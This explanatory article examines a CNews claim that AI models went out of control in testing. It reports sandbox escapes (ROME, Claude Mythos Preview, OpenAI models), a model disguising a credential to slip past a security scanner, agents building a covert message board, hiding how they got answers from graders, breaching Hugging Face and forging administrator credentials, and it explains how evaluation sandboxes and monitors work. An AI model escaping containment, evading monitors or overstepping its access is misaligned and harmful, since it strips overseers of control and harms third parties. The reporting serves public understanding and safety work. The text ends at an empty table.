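# The AI testing incidents behind CNews's report on Geoffrey Hinton and a superintelligence ban

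## What CNews wrote about Hinton and AI models out of control

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence. Newspapers often call him the "godfather of AI". He is also one of the best-known people to warn about AI, and in September 2026 he backed a proposed British law against developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

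The Russian technology news site CNews (2026) covered the story on the morning of 8 September in *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал запретить сверхмощные нейросети* ("The 'godfather of AI' has called for a ban on super-powerful neural networks"). The last sentence of its introduction describes earlier testing incidents rather than Hinton's opinions. According to CNews, neural networks of «сразу нескольких технологических гигантов» (literally, "several technology giants at once") had earlier got out of control («выходили из-под контроля») while being tested. They had done things nobody had authorised, and among these CNews includes hacking the IT systems of other companies («взламывали ИТ-системы других компаний»).

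CNews doesn't name a company, give a date or describe a test in that sentence. Readers have to work out which events it meant by comparing the wording with the incidents that were public by then.

The last two words, «других компаний» ("other companies"), are the easiest to misread. They mean companies other than the technology giants whose models were under test. The victims could be any businesses, including AI firms, but nothing in the Russian supports the reading that the developers' models hacked one another, with OpenAI's breaking into Google, for example. «Сразу» is a lesser source of confusion. On its own it means "at once", but before a word for a number it only adds emphasis, roughly "no fewer than", so the incidents need not have happened at the same time.

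The sentence breaks down into five claims that one can check:

1. Several technology giants had such a model. «Нескольких» is vague about the number. Three companies would satisfy it comfortably and two would do at a stretch, but a single company's incident, however bad, cannot carry the sentence alone.
2. The models went out of control. This is the loosest of the five. It could cover a model that breaks out of the place where its operators put it, a model that ignores its instructions, or one that does damage while nobody is watching.
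3. It happened during testing. That rules out a good deal: criminals who use a chatbot to write malware, for instance, or a customer whose coding assistant wipes a database.
4. The actions were unauthorised. In a hacking test the operator asks the model to break into something, so hacking as such is no offence there. The model has to do something that the operator did not permit.
5. Some of those actions were break-ins at other companies. A mock target does not count, and neither does the developer's own network. «Взламывали» most naturally means that the hacking succeeded, and the plural «компаний» calls for more than one victim.

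The fourth and fifth are joined by «в том числе» ("including"), which makes the break-ins one kind of unauthorised action among others. On a strict reading, the claim is true if every giant had a model that took unauthorised actions, even if only some of those models hacked anybody. Most readers would probably take it as the stronger claim that several companies' models had each hacked somebody. Different incidents fit the two readings, and the grammar allows both.

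«Ранее» ("earlier") sets only an end point, 8 September 2026. The incident must have been public by then, because CNews could hardly have been referring to a break-in that was still secret.

### CNews's own claim

This accusation is CNews's own, not Hinton's. In the first sentence of its three-sentence introduction, CNews writes that Hinton "believes" («считает») uncontrolled development may threaten humanity. In the second, it writes that "in his assessment" («по его оценке») the risks will grow if progress keeps outrunning control and regulation. In the third, which starts with "earlier", it states the incidents as fact, without attributing them to him.

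Reporters commonly add background sentences like this, often from their own site's archive, and CNews had run its own articles on AI incidents in August. The sentence summarizes several events in one line for readers who wanted to get to Hinton, so words like "giants" or "out of control" may be too loose to interpret closely.

The opening of the article's body does not identify the incidents either. CNews cites The Times for Hinton's warning and recalls that he had earlier spoken of personally seeing signs of self-awareness in AI. The links there lead to CNews's own reference entries, including those on The Times and Britain, and not to any report of a hacked company.

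### Hinton's statement and the Sobel bill

Hinton's statement appeared in The Times on 7 September, according to the Russian news site Вести.ru's *Крестный отец ИИ предупредил о риске разработки суперинтеллекта для человечества*. A fuller version is in ИноСМИ's *«Крестный отец ИИ» выступил с пугающим прогнозом* (2026), a Russian translation of a Daily Mail article from the same day. Hinton's argument is short. Scientists do not agree on whether anyone can develop superintelligence safely and keep it under control. To develop it now would therefore be extremely reckless, because losing control of an AI more intelligent than people could be catastrophic and might even end in human extinction. (Вести.ru has "extremely unwise" where ИноСМИ has "extremely reckless". Both are translating an English statement, so little hangs on the adjective.)

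Hinton had already backed the condition about scientific agreement in October 2025, when he joined Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and others in signing a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted a prohibition to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

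In September 2026, the existing argument was tied to a new bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on Tuesday 8 September, the day of the CNews article. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published the text the day before Sobel introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

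ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can get round or disable the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention how intelligent the system is. Developing such a system, intentionally or recklessly, would be a crime. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

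ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills", which it treats as signs that superintelligence is getting close. The first, which bears directly on the CNews sentence, is the ability "to independently gain unauthorised access to information systems, networks or digital infrastructure". "Independently" here means that any human involvement is nominal, amounts to supplying resources at the system's direction, or otherwise falls short of real control over the steps that matter. A model that broke into a company during a test, with nobody directing the steps, would clearly be showing this skill. The draft would make it an offence to do work designed to materially improve the skill. Measuring the skill is different from improving it, and the draft lets ministers prescribe evaluation methods as evidence of whether a model has improved.

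The bill had little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual member without government backing, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely pass. The day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it, though ministers were looking at narrower measures on national security risks. A week later, more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reported the government's reply that a ban was not the right approach.

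On 3 September, the US senator Bernie Sanders had also announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). So such bans had been in the news for several days when CNews wrote its article.

### Whether Hinton cited the incidents

Hinton's September statement, as the Russian outlets quote it, is entirely about what might happen if somebody builds superintelligence. He mentions no test, hacking or company, and there is no testing incident in the rest of the Daily Mail article either. He didn't need one for his argument, since he had already signed a call for a ban in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

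Sobel connected AI hacking to the ban. Arguing for his bill in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he opened with the Hugging Face break-in, which he called the first known case of an AI system hacking a company autonomously and presented as an early warning. Since the bill's own sponsor had used a hacking incident this way, it is easier to see why a journalist writing about Hinton and the ban would mention such incidents as background. This does not show that CNews took the sentence from Sobel, who wrote about one developer's models, while CNews wrote about models from several developers.

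Hinton's remarks in August are harder to connect to a specific incident. On 6 August the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ (Prime) reported a warning from him under the headline *Человеку будет труднее контролировать ИИ, предупредил эксперт* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), "Humans will find it harder to control AI, an expert has warned", and tagged the story CNN and OpenAI. The OpenAI tag may refer to the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) wrote on 30 July that OpenAI had revealed the attack "last week", so the news was about a fortnight old when Prime's story appeared, and an interviewer might well have raised it. But the tag could equally refer to something else about the company.

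Six days later, Аргументы Недели published *Ученые опасаются, что нейросети обучатся хакерству* (2026), "Scientists fear that neural networks will learn hacking", with a summary line about Hinton's warning that loss of control over AI was inevitable. By mid-August, at least one Russian newspaper was mentioning Hinton and hacking together. It is unclear from the headline whether the fear about hacking was Hinton's own or that of other scientists.

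So Hinton may have cited an incident in August, but there is no sign that he did in September. This matters less than it might for identifying CNews's incidents, because he did not make the claim himself.

### How developers test a model for hacking ability

The words "testing" and "unauthorised" are hard to interpret here without knowing what such a test involves. Developers and outside bodies run evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. They want to learn, preferably before a model's release, how well it can hack. Asking it questions about computer security doesn't show this, just as a written exam doesn't show whether somebody can drive.

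The tester therefore sets the model up as an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps with tools. The model reads the task and writes a command. An ordinary program runs the command and returns the output, such as a list of files or an error message. The model reads the output and writes its next command. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, usually without a person approving each one.

The computer sits inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching outside systems. The sandbox is often a group of simulated computers with network rules that block traffic to the internet. Perfect isolation is hard to achieve because the sandbox usually needs some outside connections, and each one is a possible way out. The model usually runs on other machines and has to send its commands in, and many tasks need software that the agent must fetch.

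The task is often a capture-the-flag exercise, a format that human hackers have long used for competitions and training. The player must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Marking is easy because a computer only has to compare two strings. But an agent can get full marks for submitting the right string by any method, unless somebody checks how it got the string.

A developer might invent a shoe shop called Fennel Shoes, build its website and customer database inside a sandbox, and hide a flag, the text "FLAG-7391", among the customer records. The developer then tells an agent to break in and report the flag. The agent finds that the site's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. It types in a database command instead of a shoe size, gets the records back and reports the flag. The developer authorised all of this hacking.

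Suppose the shop's builder made a mistake and the search box has no flaw to exploit, but the agent still has its task. If somebody has also left the sandbox connected to the internet, and a real shop called Fennel Shoes exists, the agent may find it, mistake it for the target and break in. It has then entered a production system, which is a system that an organisation uses for its real work.

The same test could also go wrong if the sandbox is closed except for a small service that lets the agent download software, and the agent discovers a flaw in that service. If the service's maker does not know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The agent could use the flaw to reach the internet, work out where the developer might keep the answers to the exercise, and break into another company's server to look for them.

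CNews's words "unauthorised" and "hacked" fit both accidents, but "out of control" fits the zero-day accident better. The agent in that accident got through a barrier that was in place, while the agent that attacked the real shoe shop was trying to follow its instructions in a sandbox its builders had failed to close. A newspaper can fairly call either one a loss of control, but the two failures need different fixes. Sobel's account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which models looked for ways to cheat and escaped the test environment, resembles the zero-day accident.

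Developers often run these tests with reduced safeguards, which makes both kinds of accident more likely. A public chatbot will usually refuse to break into a shoe shop, and separate filters may block the request before the model answers. If the model refuses during a hacking test, the tester learns that the refusal works but not how well the model could hack. That ability matters if a criminal finds a way round the refusals, as people regularly do. So the developer switches off some of the protections to see the model's full ability.

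The fact that a model hacked a company with its safeguards reduced does not show that the version on sale would do the same, since the public version might have declined the Fennel Shoes task at the first step. But the test version is also the one most willing to attack, and while it runs, the sandbox is the main protection for everyone else.

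## Escapes from test environments reported before 21 July 2026

Before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, three public reports had each described an AI model escaping its developer's sandbox. None describes a break-in at another company, so none can explain the whole CNews sentence. They are still relevant to the count of "several technology giants" because they concern three different developers.

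### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an open-source agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. A team linked to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, built it on one of Alibaba's Qwen models and described the project in *Let It Flow* (2025). Most of this technical report is about software for training agents, but its section on safety data contains an account of ROME misbehaving.

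The ROME incident happened during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent attempts a task in a sandbox, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROME could run code in its sandbox.

A firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some looked like attempts to probe the internal network, and others like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing heavy calculations. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured network controls or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the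 agent was running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

The paper confirms the press reports of both an outside connection and mining. The agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an address outside the company, which can bypass defences against incoming traffic. It also used some of the graphics chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the mining as an attempt, but the researchers write that they observed it. They do not say how much was mined.

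No prompt had asked for a connection or for mining, and the tasks required neither. The researchers call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning roughly that the agent picked up useful means unprompted. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects this to an old worry among safety researchers that powerful AIs tend to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever their final goal is. Money and computing power are the usual examples.

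This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the agent took the actions. The account doesn't show that mining ever improved the agent's score, which would support the idea that training had encouraged it. It also doesn't identify who controlled the outside address. A remote-access connection needs a machine at the other end that will accept it, so knowing who owned that machine would help show whether the agent came up with the idea alone or found it in, say, a malicious file among its training materials.

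According to Semafor, ROME was stopped after the alarms. The researchers then built training tasks with hidden dangers, such as a coding job that could lead the agent to change protected system files, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour. The paper dates from December 2025, and Axios covered it on 7 March 2026, six months before the CNews article.

ROME clearly fits two of the five claims, that the agent was out of control and that its actions were unauthorised. It would also add Alibaba to the list of giants, although the press calls the team "Alibaba-affiliated" or "Alibaba-backed" and does not treat ROME as a flagship Alibaba product. The claim about testing fits only loosely, because the incident happened during training, which changes a model rather than measuring it, and CNews did not use the ordinary Russian word for training, «обучение». The claim about break-ins does not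 fit, since the only network the agent reportedly probed was an internal one.

### Claude Mythos Preview's escape

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also disclosed an escape in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic decided against a public release. The Next Web (2026) reported on 8 April that only approved partners doing defensive security work would get access.

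The model had instructions to attempt the escape. During a test, Anthropic put an earlier version of the model in a secured sandbox with a simulated user, a stand-in for the person who would normally give instructions. The simulated user told it to try to get out and find a way to message the researcher in charge.

The model escaped its test environment. It then found a way to reach the wider internet through a system that was supposed to connect to only a few chosen services, and it emailed the researcher. The model had been told to send a message, but the researcher did not expect it at that moment and, according to Futurism, learned of the success from the email while eating a sandwich.

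After escaping, the model publicly posted details of its exploit without being prompted to, according to the Substack writer kenhuangus. This was a different kind of misbehaviour from the escape, which the developer had requested in order to find holes in its sandbox, preferably before outsiders learned of them.

It is less clear whether the internet access was also unauthorised. Sending an email from the sandbox requires an outside connection, so the instruction plausibly covered one. But the model obtained much broader access than a single email needs, and the simulated user had not asked for that. Anthropic counted the access among the more concerning parts of the episode.

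Short press accounts tend to omit that Mythos was instructed to escape. For example, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, mention that Mythos escaped and gained internet access it was not supposed to have in order to email a researcher about a task. Someone who read only that sentence would think Mythos escaped without being told to. A CNews journalist who relied on a similar summary could easily have counted Mythos as a model that "went out of control", even though that describes only part of what it did.

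The Mythos incident clearly fits the claim about testing, and the model's public posting fits the claim about unauthorised actions. "Out of control" is a stretch for an escape that the testers requested, but a fair description of a model that then published the method. There is no report that Mythos broke into another company. The incident adds Anthropic to the count of developers.

### OpenAI's model and the GitHub post

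The third report, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, appeared on 20 July 2026, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure. It is about an unreleased general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. In May, the model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous mathematical problem about how often points on a plane can be the same distance apart. OpenAI then gave a limited group inside the company monitored access to it.

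One of the incidents took place during an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a substantial improvement by using a new way to reduce the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made in training) towards the end of a run. Its operators had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules required entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project that other people can examine.

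The model followed the contest's rules. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened the pull request on the public GitHub site. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. The instructions conflicted, which makes the choice of GitHub easier to understand, and a person might have made the same mistake about which rule applied. The conflict doesn't excuse getting round the sandbox, because the model could tell from the block that it was not supposed to have outside access.

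OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but the method had already spread. Six later record entries cited it, cutting the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus found the OpenAI model's submission, used its discoveries and credited it. The sandbox failure in OpenAI's test thus affected Prime Intellect's test of Opus, although no one had hacked anyone else's systems.

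OpenAI also describes the model defying a control more plainly. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and stated this purpose both to its user and in its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model obtained the solutions or who ran the servers. Kahn and Forlini report that the model did not hack into any other company's systems in these earlier incidents.

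OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. The older controls had mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a forbidden sequence of steps when each step looked harmless.

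OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. These included an unjustified attempt to access other OpenAI employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access to the model. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards.

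### Whether it was the model that attacked Hugging Face

Kahn and Forlini reported on 21 July that "this same model", the one in the GitHub case, was one of the Hugging Face attackers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* calls the GitHub case "a separate incident". This doesn't contradict their report, because one model can be involved in two incidents and Axios doesn't say whether the models were different.

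In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) mentions the previous day's post only to explain that it had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the hacking test. One could infer that the safeguards belonged to the same model, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Its longer account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the main attacker Internal Model 1 and does not connect it to the model behind the mathematical result.

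OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes the main attacker as a research model that was trained to be highly persistent and used by only a small number of staff. This closely resembles the model in the July post, but OpenAI had more than one unreleased model at the time. The same report mentions a different one that got into the company's own systems on 19 July.

The dates are the best reason to doubt that Internal Model 1 produced the unit distance result. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May. According to the August account, the training runs for a group of new research models, including Internal Model 1, began during May and June. Internal Model 1 would therefore have had less than three weeks to start training, solve a problem that had been open for nearly 80 years and have the solution written up. That seems too fast, though it isn't impossible. Internal Model 1 could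 also be a later version of the model that solved the problem, in which case "the same model" would be partly right.

The models' later use is weaker evidence. On 20 July OpenAI wrote that the long-running model was back in limited use, and five days later it stopped all use of Internal Model 1. These look like two different models, but OpenAI only connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so whoever wrote that day's post may not have known about the connection. Whether they are the same model remains unsettled, but OpenAI counts as one company either way.

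The GitHub incident matches the claims about testing, loss of control and unauthorised action better than ROME or Mythos does. During an evaluation, the model got through a working barrier to do something its operators had ruled out. The incident does not match the claim about a break-in, because the only security the model defeated was OpenAI's, and it used GitHub in a way that is open to everyone.

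## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a hacking evaluation. The models escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days inside the servers, looking for answers to the test.

Hugging Face published a long technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August and has 37 pages, according to Fortune (2026). The two accounts agree on the main events, though they draw on different evidence. OpenAI had records of what its agents did and wrote, while Hugging Face had its own server logs and some of the agents' logs, which it recovered from a machine the agents had used as a base.

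### Hugging Face, ExploitGym and the two models

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models, datasets and small applications called Spaces. Its servers process the files in uploaded datasets, so they constantly handle material from strangers. The programmer Willison (2026), in *8 posts tagged “openai-hugging-face-incident”*, relays the developer Martin Alderson's remark that a company with so many services running other people's models and code gives an attacker unusually many places to try. Hugging Face is also an obvious place to look for the answers to an AI test, because researchers often store their benchmarks there.

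The test was *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code of web pages, and in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent must turn a flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag. *CyberGym* (2025), an older related benchmark, has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects and is less demanding because the agent only has to show that it can trigger the flaw. Much of what OpenAI's agents broke into or copied belonged to CyberGym, even though they were working on ExploitGym.

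OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own machines. ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved, according to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security.

Two OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many copies ran at once, and each copy, called an agent here, had its own task and sandbox. OpenAI had intended most of the agents to work alone. Most of the activity came from Internal Model 1 (IM1), a highly persistent research model that OpenAI had also trained to work with other agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is about the same size as IM1. It was already a commercial product, but the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

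### The first message and the first internet access, May and June

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Agents still needed ordinary software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI ran inside its own network. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, which made it a possible way out of the sandboxes. Many agents could also reach it with a shared login, so they could use it to leave things for one another.

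On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not open. The agent tried to get internet access through Artifactory and failed, but it happened to leave a file on the server.

Four days later, an agent in another training run was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI identifies this as the first message on what became a message board. Other agents found such notes on 13 May and started writing their own. The shared login let them do this without hacking anything.

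By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the wider internet through Artifactory, partly by using information on the message board. That evening, other agents wrote data to Hugging Face through a web cache that OpenAI provided for some tasks. They had found six access tokens (strings that work like passwords) that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these to create a repository (a storage space for files) and set up a small application that relayed their web traffic.

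OpenAI's agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has found no evidence that the two events were connected, and the agents in May belonged to an unrelated research project. The May events also don't fit CNews's phrase "during testing" well, because they happened during training, as did ROME's cryptocurrency mining.

The later events fit those words much better. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used a previously unknown flaw to give themselves administrator rights on Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside OpenAI's network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

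OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that the leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July, did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That may well be true, but other staff had noticed the board twice by then, in late May and on 27 June.

### The package server's failure and return, 4 to 8 July

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash late on 4 July (times are in UTC, as in OpenAI's report). When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by the early hours of 6 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the same day and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

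The repairs kept the agents off the internet for about two days. Just after midnight on 8 July, they reached a public page listing bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. By that afternoon they had a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names instead of files. Around 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

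OpenAI had dealt with a compromised package server and resumed testing without realising that the agents could still communicate and get out. Three days after the message board came back, the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### The customer's application on Modal, 9 July

Modal rents out cloud computing power for AI work. One of its customers had put an application online that ran CyberGym, and anyone could use it without logging in. An IM1 agent found the application on 9 July while searching for ExploitGym solutions.

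The application was meant to run code that people submitted, but the agent went further than the application's owner had intended. By the end of the day, agents had full control of the customer's container, the closed-off part of a computer where the application ran. The first agent searched it for a solution that an earlier test might have left behind and found nothing useful. But the agents now had a machine outside OpenAI's network, which they used as a base for the rest of the campaign.

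The intruders got into one customer's application on Modal but not the rest of the platform. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published the open application and that Modal's platform was not compromised. Willison reproduces his statement, and OpenAI agrees with it.

The base on Modal also explains why published accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered agent logs from the base and used them to reconstruct 17,613 actions, the total given on the replay page of its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. These actions run from the early morning of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, so noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports four and a half days. That includes two days the agents spent preparing elsewhere. An extract in skybrian-links' *A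 technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* puts the time inside Hugging Face at roughly two and a half days. OpenAI's dates support this figure, because its agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, a little under two and a half days before the last recorded action.

On 9 July, agents also found a leaked login for a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The company stores software packages and container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The agents used the account until 13 July to store data, credentials and attack tools.

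### The spread through Hugging Face, 10 to 13 July

On the morning of 10 July an IM1 agent found 14 more Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset. The tokens belonged to ordinary users and let anyone who held them upload files. The agent checked that they worked and posted them on the message board, where any other agent could get them.

These tokens gave the agents the access of ordinary users. The agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems through two flaws in the way its servers processed datasets. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a server reveal some of its files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. That afternoon, another dataset made a server run an agent's commands. Hugging Face initially wrote that both flaws let the attacker run code, but according to its later timeline and OpenAI's report, the first flaw only disclosed files.

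In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines managed as a unit) and control of a host machine in another. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets.

Over the rest of the weekend the agents collected credentials for databases, cloud services, code storage and the company's messaging platform. Late on 12 July they connected the container on Modal to Hugging Face's private network, and shortly afterwards they downloaded source code the company had protected from outside access. On 13 July they changed a private code repository and proposed an edit to Hugging Face's software. The proposed edit was a draft and never became part of any released product.

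GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played a smaller part. One created a repository with an exposed user token. Another repeated the second dataset attack, ran code on a different server, and tried to get wider access to the cluster, but Hugging Face's controls blocked it. Others copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, and posted on the message board. IM1's agents did nearly everything else, including the main chain of break-ins.

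Across both models, agents sometimes tried to hide from the automated graders how they had obtained their answers.

It is debatable how impressive the hacking was. In the extract that skybrian-links reproduces, Hugging Face writes that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that most of the agents' actions led nowhere. The volume of actions made the attack hard to handle, because the few successful steps were buried among thousands of failures. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, thinks that even a freely available model from 2025 could have done something similar with the right tools, and that people were surprised only because they had expected OpenAI's sandboxes to be better. The dispute doesn't affect the CNews sentence, because a model can get out of control without being a brilliant hacker.

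### Administrator access at OpenAI, by 19 July

The agents also attacked OpenAI. Beginning on 9 July, IM1 agents replaced a trusted CyberGym image in Artifactory's store with one of their own, so that a test machine might later run it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. On 13 July, agents broke into Artifactory again and stole the key it used to sign administrator credentials, which allowed them to create administrator credentials themselves.

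The most serious intrusion came on Sunday 19 July, six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. Agents broke out of a container and took full control of the machine it was running on. In a separate evaluation, a different unreleased model found copies of the stolen signing key and the code for using it, which earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. Its agents forged new administrator credentials without repeating the original attack.

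From there the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from the company's cloud storage. Some of these belonged to the security software meant to detect intruders. The agents also set up new connections in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet.

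OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 that day, and responders started shutting down ExploitGym at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read the secrets, took over the underlying machine and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, an agent also solved its assigned challenge in the intended way.

OpenAI says this activity on its own network did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI is also not one of the "other companies" in CNews's report, but the activity is relevant to the claim that the models went out of control, because agents had administrator access to computers that OpenAI relied on to run and contain them.

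### How the companies discovered the connection

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The company uses language models to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion in the week of 13 July. The agents had done most of the damage over a weekend. Hugging Face's response included improving its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company down.

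Hugging Face disclosed the attack on Thursday 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. It could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but not whose system it was. It guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Nobody had yet considered that a leading developer might have switched off some safeguards for a test and lost control of the test.

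To understand the attack, Hugging Face needed to feed thousands of malicious commands to an AI model. The commercial models it tried first refused because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the incident on 20 July as an attack by an AI agent from an unnamed source.

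OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected any of its data there. OpenAI's own alarm went off two days later, but the company still saw no connection at first.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored in the account at Organization 1, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an attack on its systems. It had also come across the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August. In that account, OpenAI realised that it was the source of the attack only when it asked for help with the credentials.

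Responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. It announced its involvement the next day, 21 July.

### Whose systems the agents entered and what they took

News reports often fail to distinguish a compromised platform from a misused account. A platform is compromised when an intruder gets into systems that the company runs, which may put all its customers at risk. Misusing an account means logging in as one customer, typically with a password that the customer leaked. This access is still unauthorised, but the company's defences have not failed.

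On 28 July OpenAI added that, besides compromising Hugging Face, its models had accessed four accounts on four other services during the same incident. The models had used one account as a relay and base for the attack and another for storage. They had only read from the remaining two, which played no part in the break-in. Judging by the descriptions in the August report, the relay was almost certainly the application on Modal, and the storage account was almost certainly the one at Organization 1. OpenAI has not named the other two services. Fortune (2026) said the agents had "breached" all four services, which is too strong for at least three of them.

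| Owner | What the agents did | What they took or changed | Kind of intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
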